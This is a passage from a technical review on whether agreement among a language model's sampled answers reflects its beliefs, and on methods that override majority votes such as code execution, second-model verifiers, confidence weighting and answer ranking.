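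A shared misconception is a kind of stable belief, and it differs from a correct belief mainly in being false. None of the four tests can establish whether an answer is true without outside evidence. Linked questions can still distinguish a misconception that the model reasons with from a false sentence that it has only memorized. For example, a model that believed whales are fish should also give wrong answers about how whales breathe.

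Bets are the most useful test for narrowed output. Two models might each answer A in every sample, one with a credence of 0.6 and the other with 0.99. Both should accept an even bet on A, but only the second should risk two dollars to win one, because that bet breaks even at a credence of two thirds. The explanations can apply together, and a model with a real but moderate belief may well have narrowed output.

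### Linked questions and rewordings

Matta and colleagues tested coherence on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025. They drew 16 samples per question at temperature 0.5 and used a language model to group the final answers by meaning. After excluding refusals and unfinished samples, they measured agreement as the share of samples in the largest group and treated it as the model's confidence, or credence. Their temperature was lower than the one Keeling and Street consider natural.

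The first test used questions that take two steps, such as "In which city was the director of *Fight Club* born?" To answer, the model must identify the director as David Fincher and then say where he was born. The researchers also asked for the second step alone, supplying Fincher's name. They argue that the model should be at least as confident on this question as on the full one, since a correct answer to the full question requires both steps. It was less confident in 31.0% of cases.

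Sampling noise could produce a good part of this figure. If a model's true agreement were 0.7 on both questions, measured agreement would be lower on the second in about 42% of comparisons between two sets of 16 samples. Even if true agreement rose from 0.7 to 0.8, measured agreement would fall about 19% of the time. Matta and colleagues describe the drops as substantial, but the violation rate alone doesn't distinguish large drops from small ones. In five other models, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of seven to nine percentage points.

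A deeper problem is that a perfectly coherent agent can fail this test. Suppose a model wrongly believes, with a credence of 0.95, that Quentin Tarantino directed *Fight Club*, and is sure that he was born in Knoxville. Its credence that the film's director was born in Knoxville is then at least 0.95. If told that the director is David Fincher, it might be only 50% sure that he was born in Denver. The test counts this drop in confidence from 0.95 to 0.5 as a violation, but all these credences can belong to one consistent set of beliefs.

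The rules of probability require a weaker relation between the questions. The credence in an answer $y$ to the full question must equal a sum over every possible first step $z$:

$$c(y) = \sum_z c(z)\,c(y \mid z)$$

Another test in the same study keeps only the term for the correct first step. It multiplies the confidence in that step by the confidence in the second step and compares the product with the confidence in the full question. The two differed by 0.257 on average. In the Knoxville example they would differ by more than 0.9, though the model is again coherent. Both tests are valid only when the model gives almost no credence to a wrong first step. Restricting them to such questions would show how much of the 31% remains.

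The second kind of test compared pairs of sentences that express the same fact in different words. The model's confidence shifted by an average of 0.163 between them. Noise matters here too, since two sets of 16 samples with the same true agreement would differ by about 0.13 on average if that agreement were 0.7, and by about 0.06 if it were 0.95. The measure can also miss a failure, because it compares the size of the largest group of answers under each wording without checking whether the answers match. A model that unanimously answered "Paris" to one wording and "Lyon" to the other would show no shift, although this is one of the patterns to expect if its output has narrowed.

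Results from nine other models give better evidence that wording matters. For each fact, Matta and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of confidence across several wordings. With 16 samples, noise alone can produce a standard deviation of at most 0.125, and seven of the nine models averaged more than that, from 0.14 to 0.27. Asking Llama-3-8B to reason step by step brought its confidence on two-step questions closer to the product rule but hardly reduced its sensitivity to wording.

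### A fault in the belief or in the measurement

When sampled frequencies break the rules of probability, either the model's credences are incoherent, or they are coherent and the frequencies do not match them. Matta and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a way to tell the two causes apart. If a measure of confidence stays the same under rewording but still breaks the rules of probability, incoherent credences are the more likely cause.

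Sampled agreement changes under rewording, so by this standard the 31% can't be attributed to the model's beliefs. Yet elsewhere the paper calls the violations "genuine model incoherence" and "model-level failures", which is too strong. An agent that always gave the answer it considered most likely would have an agreement of 1 on every question, whatever its credences, and small disturbances from random token choices would produce differences in agreement that are weak evidence about its beliefs. It is safer to conclude that agreement, measured this way, does not behave like a coherent credence. The cause makes no practical difference to someone who wants to use agreement as a probability.

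Two alternatives to agreement in the same study did no better. One was the probability the model stated when asked how likely its answer was to be correct, and the other was the probability it gave to the word "True" when asked to check the answer. Stated confidence violated the two-step test only 4.9% of the time, but mainly because it was almost always close to 1. When the samples gave several different answers to one question, the model was nearly certain of each, and the sum of its stated probabilities differed from 1 by about 5 on average. Agreement also separated right from wrong answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.56 for stated confidence.

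### One belief behind many decisions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether one hidden number per case can predict how a model will respond to many different requests about that case. The cases covered three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome. There were 500 cases for each question, and each of nine models gave 16 responses per case at temperature 1.

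Three of the responses were judgments of probability and the other 13 were decisions. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For example, the model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least one third, asked whether to screen if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. Someone who wants the best average result should act the same way under all three descriptions.

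The statistical model assigns each case a latent belief $z$ between 0 and 1. The model's stated probability varies around $z$, and the chance that it takes a given action rises with $z$:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha + \beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from the probability judgments alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, and they remained accurate for a kind of decision, or a whole subject area, left out when fitting the statistical model. Adding a second hidden number did not improve predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and many required a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent rule. This framing effect was largely absent in the strongest model they examined, OpenAI's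 GPT-5.6 Terra.

If $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the chance of acting equals $z$, so sampling faithfully reflects the model's belief. With a steeper slope, such as $\beta = 10$, a model with a belief of 0.6 acts about 98% of the time. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models come closer to acting whenever $z$ passes a threshold, which means a steep slope. A capable model's decisions would then agree almost completely across samples in many cases where its belief is moderate, as the argument from rational choice predicts. Smolin and Wilder did not observe this agreement directly, because they collected only one response of each kind per case.

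Single stated probabilities worked much better here than in the study by Matta and colleagues. For the best models, one stated probability achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. This study included much stronger models. It also asked about a fixed event instead of an answer the model had just given, which may make the model less likely to agree with itself automatically. The standards also differ, since a model that always stated half its true credence would break the rules of probability but could still have a single latent belief that predicts its decisions.

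The common factor might lie in the cases and not in the model. A patient's age, for instance, could push all 16 responses in the same direction even if the model formed no overall judgment of the patient. This is less likely if the model generalizes to new kinds of decisions, since it then also has to apply unfamiliar thresholds correctly. Evidence from a single case would be more direct because the patient is held constant.

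### Branching after shared reasoning

Some of that evidence comes from branching runs in the same study. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, without being told to give a number. From each piece, the researchers sampled five continuations that stated a probability. If the reasoning text had no effect, continuations of the same text would be no more alike than continuations of different texts.

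Stated probabilities were considerably more alike within a branch, where they all started from the same reasoning, than across branches. The intraclass correlation, here the share of the variance within a case that comes from differences between branches, was typically around 0.5. For example, the correlation would be 0.5 if the branches' average probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the probabilities within each branch did too. The figure may understate the effect of reasoning in general, because the final prompt asked the model to reason again before stating a number, so some reasoning also varied within each branch.

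In a second experiment with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, responses predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces, sometimes by a wide margin. Responses that followed different pieces still had some predictive value. Both results suggest that a model starts with a rough view of a case and then develops a separate version of it in each run. This fits the earlier finding that separate chains can each settle firmly on different answers. An average over samples mixes these run-specific beliefs, and the spread of the samples doesn't show how uncertain any one belief was.

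### Whether a belief survives among others

A belief can be strong by itself but fragile in combination with other things a model accepts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, by Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), gives an example. A model may assign high probability to both "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The two true beliefs look equally strong, but the model has not ruled out a rival to the one about Oslo.

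Dies and colleagues define the graded stability of a belief $P$ as the share of other claims that leave it standing:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of claims } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of claims } x}$$

Here $x$ ranges over the claims in the test, other than $P$, that the model does not disbelieve, and $t$ is a threshold for belief. If $P$ stays above $t$ given 80 of 100 such claims, its stability is 0.8.

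The study estimated the probabilities with probes that sort statements into true, false and neither. It estimated $\Pr(P \mid x)$ by applying a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P." The 12 models were released in 2024 and early 2025 and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The statements concerned city locations, medical treatments and word meanings. The threshold was the lowest "true" probability of any statement that the probe classed as true. This can be as low as one third, so the study can count a statement as a "belief" even if the probe gives it a less than even chance of being true.

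The strength of a belief predicted less than half of the variation in its stability. Some of the remaining variation is surely measurement error, but in 99% of comparisons between two models, the same claims tended to be unusually stable or fragile. Agreement among answers to one question measures strength at best, so it would probably miss much of the variation in stability, although the study did not compare agreement with stability.

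To see whether stability affects behavior, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of similar strength and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with median differences of 0.011 to 0.026 in the average change in probability per challenge. The confidence interval included zero for 24 combinations, and one combination pointed clearly the other way. The measure also counted a model as having moved if it became more sure of its answer under pressure. The consistent direction is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that stability predicts whether a model will abandon an answer.

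The study also shows that judgments of coherence depend heavily on the standard used. At most 0.21% of the pairs of claims exactly satisfied the rules of the study's three-valued version of probability, but making a pair coherent typically required adjusting each probability by only 1.5 percentage points for city locations, 5.2 for medical treatments and 6.2 for word meanings. Human beliefs would also fail the exact test. Dies and colleagues stress that a stable belief can still be false, and that an error resistant to all counterevidence would receive a high score.

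### What a belief is

How strongly agreement supports attributing a belief to a model also depends on what a belief is. On one view, a belief is a disposition to act. Economists often use a version of this view, in which a credence is whatever number best describes an agent's choices. Agreement is then direct evidence of one disposition, the tendency to give a certain answer to a certain prompt. But someone who believes that a bridge is safe will also cross it, and perhaps bet on it. Forty matching answers test only the tendency to say that the bridge is safe. On this view, the consistent decisions that Smolin and Wilder found are much better evidence of belief.

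On another view, a belief is an internal state that represents the world and helps cause behavior. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean such a state, because they hope to learn about the model's processing and not just summarize its choices. On this view, agreement is evidence of belief only to the extent that the internal state controls the samples, and temperature alone can weaken that control. Probes of the model's internal states offer more direct evidence. Tan and colleagues' probes could often detect an error even when every sample repeated it, but that doesn't prove the model believed otherwise. As Keeling and Street note, a probe can find information about truth in a state that is not a belief or does not represent degrees of confidence. They conclude that language models plausibly have such degrees of confidence, but that this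 is unproven.

A third view, interpretationism, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behavior well enough. Smolin and Wilder designed their study with this definition in mind, though they do not claim that it is correct. When a model's sampled answers all agree, its answer to that question is easy to predict, but a simpler description may predict it as well as a belief does. If the model habitually picks the option in position C, for example, "it picks C" predicts the answer without mentioning belief. An interpreter has reason to attribute beliefs only when one attribution predicts many different responses.

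The philosopher Donald Davidson required more than successful prediction for attributing beliefs. In Sumpter's account, Davidson's interpreter looks for coherence, treats the speaker as mostly rational and right (charity), and uses the world they share to determine what the speaker's beliefs are about (triangulation). A model that gave consistent answers about an imaginary world would meet only the coherence condition. On this view, attributing beliefs therefore depends on accuracy as well as consistency, and a model whose answers were consistent but mostly wrong would be hard to interpret as holding beliefs about the questions.

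### Who holds it

The remaining problem is which entity holds the belief. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates, including the base model with its fixed weights, the model as it runs in a single conversation, and the personas it adopts. The choice changes what population a set of samples represents.

If the believer is the base model, 40 samples are 40 measurements of the same believer. A split of 24 to 16 could then mean that the model has a credence of 0.6 in the majority answer, provided that sampling is faithful. But the same weights can produce very different behavior in different contexts. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosophers David Chalmers, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman doubt for this reason that one set of beliefs and desires can describe the base model.

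If the believer is a single run, the same 40 samples come from 40 short-lived believers with the same training. Twenty-four concluded A and 16 concluded B, but each may have been certain, so the split doesn't show that any of them had a credence of 0.6. Beckmann and Butlin support this view by pointing out that a model writes each token using stored results from its processing of earlier tokens, which contain far more information than the words themselves. These results connect the steps of one run, but samples drawn separately don't share the results of each other's reasoning. The branching experiments partly fit this view, although responses from one run still helped to predict those from another, as one would expect from their shared training.

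A persona is a stable character with its own pattern of values and apparent beliefs, such as the helpful assistant that most chatbots present. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had led it to describe itself as conscious. Asked ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored results from its earlier turns slightly toward the ordinary assistant persona, without changing the weights or the text of the conversation. Asked ten more times, it always called itself a "language model", so its answers agreed completely within each condition but were incompatible between the two.

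Beckmann and Butlin call the experiment preliminary, and questions about a model's identity are likely to be more sensitive to persona than questions of arithmetic. They also leave open whether a persona's mind exists separately in each conversation or extends across all of that persona's conversations. If it extends across them, samples from the ordinary assistant again come from one believer, and their agreement is evidence about that believer's outlook. The agreement would still provide little evidence about how the same weights would answer under a different persona.

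## Attempts to recover what the vote discards

When a vote returns a wrong answer, the correct one may be among the answers it discarded. Running code and consulting a stronger model have corrected some of these errors, but weighting votes by the model's own confidence has rarely changed the result. Any of these methods can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### How often there is something to recover

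Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled three open reasoning models 16 times on each of 150 recent competition mathematics questions. The models were R1-8B (a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. A method that only chooses among the sampled answers could therefore gain at most 9.3 percentage points over the vote.

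When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples in 43% of cases (confidence interval 32% to 56%). In the other 57%, even a perfect judge would have had no correct answer to choose. A correct answer can also be hard to spot when it is present, because one that appears once in 16 samples has the same count as any mistake that appears once.

### Rescues and regressions

Methods that produce new answers can go beyond the original 16. Ma and Zhang call any replacement of the vote's answer an override. An override is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a correct one, and a regression if it does the reverse. With $N$ cases, $O$ overrides, $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions, the change in accuracy is

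$$\Delta A = \frac{R-D}{N} = \frac{O}{N}\left(\frac{R}{O} - \frac{D}{O}\right)$$

The remaining overrides replace one wrong answer with another, so they don't change accuracy. Suppose one method makes 9 rescues and 4 regressions on 200 questions, and another makes 5 rescues and no regressions. Both raise accuracy by 2.5 points, but the first also makes four correct answers wrong.

In the experiments, each method supplied eight new answers, and an override required at least $k$ of them to agree on a different answer from the vote's. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over models or pairs of models.

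| Source of the eight new answers | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning by the same model | +0.74 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Executed programs from the same model | +2.15 | +2.59 | +2.52 | +1.70 |
| A more accurate second model | +8.59 | +5.03 | +3.19 | +0.30 |
| A less accurate second model | −1.19 | −0.67 | +0.22 | +0.52 |

More reasoning by the same model did little because the eight new answers were drawn from the same answer distribution. The theory of voting predicts that such answers will usually favor the same winner or fail to agree. At $k = 5$, when the vote was wrong, the new samples split in 60% of cases, confirmed the wrong answer in 31% and overrode it in under 5%.

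For the second method, the model wrote Python programs to compute the answer, and the researchers ran them. When they required six matching outputs instead of five, regressions fell from 0.67 per 100 cases to zero, while rescues fell only from 2.81 to 2.59. Requiring all eight to match lost more rescues. For two thirds of the wrong votes, at least one of the eight programs produced no usable answer, which ruled out an override. The absence of regressions is encouraging but doesn't establish that the method is safe, because unanimous programs overrode the vote on only eight different questions.

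Running the programs seems to matter. In a side experiment with gpt-oss-20b, executing a set of programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but asking the model to predict the output of the same programs produced no overrides. The overrides from execution came from only five questions.

### Using the stronger model alone

A more accurate second model produced the largest gains, but that model did slightly better alone. Overrides from Qwen3-30B at $k = 5$ raised the accuracy of R1-8B from 69.6% to 83.6%. Qwen3-30B alone scored 84.2% with 16 samples and 84.0% with the same eight samples that supplied the overrides, so the 16 samples from R1-8B added computation without improving accuracy.

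The pairing of gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-30B came closest to clearly beating the stronger model. It reached about 86.0%, 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone, but the confidence interval for that difference, −0.7 to +4.4, includes zero. Ma and Zhang therefore found no clear advantage over the stronger model, though pairing two models of similar strength might still help a little. For someone who has both models, using the stronger one alone is simpler.

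### Weighting votes by confidence

A cheaper idea is to keep the original samples but count confident ones for more. Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed a version called confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC) in 2025. After each sample, the model judges whether its answer is true, and the probability it gives to "True" becomes the confidence $c_i$. The method then returns the answer with the largest total weight:

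$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly confidence affects the vote, and is separate from the sampling temperature. Suppose two samples answer A with confidences of 0.3 and 0.4, and a third answers B with 0.9. A plain vote returns A, and so does a weighted vote at $\tau = 1$, where A has 54% of the weight. At $\tau = 0.5$, B wins with 60%. A very large $\tau$ gives a plain vote, and a $\tau$ near zero returns the answer of the single most confident sample.

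In a weighted vote with many samples, the answer with the highest product of frequency and average weight wins. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.45 and the correct one 0.40, the correct answer wins only if its average weight is more than 12.5% higher than the wrong answer's. Confidence therefore has to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which Bahuguna's answer-token margins failed to do.

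According to Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, CISC matches the accuracy of plain voting with over 40% fewer samples on average. Weighting looks much worse in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Althoubi weighted votes by each of six confidence signals and by a fitted combination of all six, then compared each method with a plain vote on eight model settings and five benchmarks, using eight samples per question. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, where chance would ordinarily produce about 14.

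But most of these tests had almost no power. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of the 65,576 decisions and differed in 1,010, which is fewer than four per comparison on average. If the weighted vote won four out of four, the one-sided p-value would still be 0.06. It would have needed at least 13 wins in a row to pass the correction. Althoubi acknowledges that the tests are conservative and puts more trust in the decisions themselves.

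Weighting changed so few results that it could not have raised average accuracy by more than 1.5 points. The weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the cases where it disagreed with the unweighted vote, so if one of the two was right each time, the average gain was about 0.2 points. The benefit may well be real, but it is tiny with eight samples.

Luck imposes a further limit on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction $K$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Its accuracy is $a = K + (1-K)c$, so $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$. No confidence signal taken from the model's output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, which caps the AUROC at

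$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}$$

On GPQA Diamond, Gemma 3 12B scored 38.6%, so under this assumption it could answer about 18% of the questions without guessing, and just over half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The highest possible AUROC is then about 0.735, and agreement reached 0.605. A correct answer that lost the vote may also have been a guess, with no better reasoning behind it than the winning answer.

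### Why the reported gains differ

The 40% figure for CISC is a reduction in samples, while Althoubi measured accuracy at a fixed number of samples. A large reduction in samples can correspond to a small gain in accuracy, because the accuracy of plain voting rises slowly after the first few samples. On one benchmark, Marina and colleagues' method beat a plain vote over 99 samples while using only 18, which is 82% fewer. But when both methods used 99 samples, their accuracy differed by only about two percentage points. Confidence weighting could likewise reduce samples by 40% while improving accuracy too little for Althoubi's tests to detect.

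The number of samples might also matter, since Althoubi tested only eight. Larger samples make both kinds of vote more stable, but they don't make the weights more informative, so they won't help if correct chains aren't more confident than wrong ones on the same question.

DeepConf, another method from 2025, discards low-confidence chains before the vote. This amounts to giving those chains a weight of zero, so to improve the result, it too must remove wrong samples more often than right ones on the same question. But filtering can change the count far more than mild weights do, and Althoubi expressly left it out of his comparisons, so his results don't rule out a benefit.

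The choice of models seems a weaker explanation for the apparent conflict. Confidence at the answer token was a poor guide in the reasoning models, but weighting produced no significant gains in the models without long reasoning either. The difference between saving samples and gaining accuracy probably explains much of the conflict. Explaining the rest would require running weighting and filtering on the same large set of samples.

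### Training a program to rank the answers

Marina and colleagues don't rely on a single measure of confidence. Their method, Ranking-Improved Self-Consistency (RISC), trains a small program on questions with known answers to rank the candidates. The program uses five features of each answer:

- its count relative to the most common answer
- its length in characters
- how close its meaning is to the average meaning of all the answers
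- how well the least typical step in each of its chains fits the rest of that chain
- how many intermediate stages its chains have in common

With 99 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, RISC improved on plain voting by a relative 6.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things, 8.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps, and 3.6% on MATH-500. Accuracy was around 35% on the first two and 60% on the third, so each gain was two or three percentage points. Confidence weighting gained much less in Althoubi's tests, though the models, questions and sample sizes were different.

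The ranker needs training on labeled questions similar to those it will be used on. On MATH-500, its accuracy averaged 59.8% after training on mathematics but 52.4% after training on PopQA. Althoubi saw the same problem with his fitted combination of six signals. Across all five benchmarks, including the one he fitted it on, it separated right from wrong answers slightly better than agreement did, but it did no better on the other four alone.

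Some of the gain may come from cleaning up bad output. On MATH-500, another model, Olmo-3-7B, often lost votes because its chains stopped at an intermediate step without giving a final answer. RISC handled these cases better than CISC did, and Marina and colleagues attribute its large gain there to this. A stricter answer-extraction script might achieve much the same without any ranking.

### A second model as an error detector

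Neither weighting nor ranking can help when every sample gives the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues designed their cross-model probe for such cases. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer, and a small classifier estimates from the verifier's activations whether the answer is wrong. The final score combines this estimate, $s_V$, with one from the first model's own activations, $s_M$:

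$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

The researchers chose $\lambda$ on a validation set. Adding the verifier improved the detection of self-consistent errors for all four models they tested, usually by more when the probes were applied to a subject they weren't trained on. For Llama 3.1-8B's answers to science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87 with probes trained on similar questions, and from 0.73 to 0.83 with probes trained on trivia.

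Combining two models helped less when the verifier was larger. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, its own activations gave an AUROC of 0.825. A Llama verifier with 3 billion parameters gave 0.813 by itself and 0.845 in combination, so both models contributed. Llama 3.1-70B gave 0.874 by itself and 0.879 in combination. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best $\lambda$ was 1, which ignores the smaller model's activations.

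As in Ma and Zhang's experiments, a much stronger second model accounted for nearly all of the result on its own. Someone who can run a 70-billion-parameter model as a verifier could also ask it the question directly. The probe needs labeled training data and access to both models' internals, and it flags errors but doesn't supply replacement answers.

### Showing solvers a candidate answer

A second model can either solve the question from scratch or look at the answers others have given. Shen and Yao argue for solving from scratch. They derive theoretically that showing a solver a candidate answer shifts its answers toward that candidate, whether the candidate is right or wrong.

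A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a solver gives the correct answer with probability 0.50 and a particular wrong one with 0.35, for a truth margin of +0.15. If seeing a candidate makes it adopt that candidate a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, the new margin is

$$\Delta' = (1-\varepsilon)\Delta \pm \varepsilon$$

with a plus sign if the candidate is correct and a minus sign if it is the leading wrong answer. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a correct candidate raises the margin to +0.32 and the wrong one lowers it to −0.08. In the second case, adding more solvers who have all seen the wrong candidate makes the vote less accurate.

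A model that rejects a wrong answer shown alone can accept it when other text accompanies it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 145 cases in which a model had kept an assigned correct answer, both when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only a peer's wrong answer. Adding generic text that did nothing to solve the question made the model choose the wrong answer in 30% of these cases. A plausible but faulty argument about the question raised this to 54%. These rates don't apply to questions in general, because the researchers selected cases in which the model had resisted the bare answer. In 76 of the 145 cases, the assigned answer also differed from the model's own first answer.

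Shen and Yao's evidence is less direct. When a small Qwen3 model's answer partway through a chain differed from its final answer, they had three outside models read the reasoning for both and vote for one. On MuSR, a set of narrative puzzles, the panel chose the final answer 93% of the time. When only the earlier answer was correct, the panel chose it 5.6% of the time. Replacing the full reasoning with summaries of similar length raised that to 33%, but also made the panel miss more of the correct final answers. The length of an argument evidently affected the panel's choice, regardless of the argument's quality.

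They therefore built a system in which the three outside models answer such questions without seeing either candidate. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, this system averaged 73.8% over seven benchmarks, against 72.6% for a system in which four models read each other's answers and revised their own. In one case from the second system, two of the four models first gave the correct answer, but both changed it after the exchange, which turned a tie into a three-to-one vote for a wrong answer.

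The gap between the systems is small, and they differ in other ways besides what the models can see. The study also has no baseline in which an outside model answers every question alone, although Ma and Zhang's results suggest that this comparison matters most. Ma and Zhang also got a more favorable result with visible candidates. On GPQA Diamond, they showed R1-8B the leading answers and overrode the vote only when its new solutions unanimously favored another one. All 13 overrides were rescues, although several may come from the same question.

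### What to publish beside a vote

A published vote usually consists of the winning answer and perhaps its agreement. In an example from Marina and colleagues, this would leave out the correct answer. Asked "Who is the author of Intensity?" 99 times, Llama-3.1-8B answered Stephen King 48 times (including one misspelling) and Dean Koontz, the correct answer, 42 times. The other nine samples gave seven different answers.

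| Figure to publish | Value | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer counts | 48, 42 and 9 others | The winner has one serious rival |
| Margin | 6 percentage points | The winner could easily change |
| Single-sample accuracy | 42% | One sample does better here than the vote, which fails |
| Coverage with five samples | 94% | Someone able to check answers would nearly always find the correct one |

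If the counts match the true probabilities, Dean Koontz would get the most votes in about a quarter of new batches of 99 answers. The 48% agreement doesn't show this, because the same 48% would be a very stable lead if the other 51 votes were spread over 51 names. The full counts also let other researchers calculate the collision index, which Althoubi recommends publishing. It is 0.71 here, which means most of the model's errors are the same wrong answer.

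Single-sample accuracy and coverage can be measured only on tests, because they require an answer key. Reports on a system in everyday use can still include the vote counts, the margin and the rate of unusable answers. For systems that override the vote, Ma and Zhang recommend reporting rescues, regressions and the number of overrides along with overall accuracy.

The rate of unusable answers matters because missing samples can hide a failure. Suppose the model had run 120 times and 21 runs had reached the length limit without an answer. The counts above would look the same, but 17.5% of the runs would be missing, and single-sample accuracy would be 35% if they counted as wrong. The missing runs would also outnumber the winner's lead of six votes, so they could have reversed the result. Unusable answers can instead inflate the counts if software treats them as real ones. In Althoubi's data,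 one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a test with four options until he removed the responses that matched none of the options.
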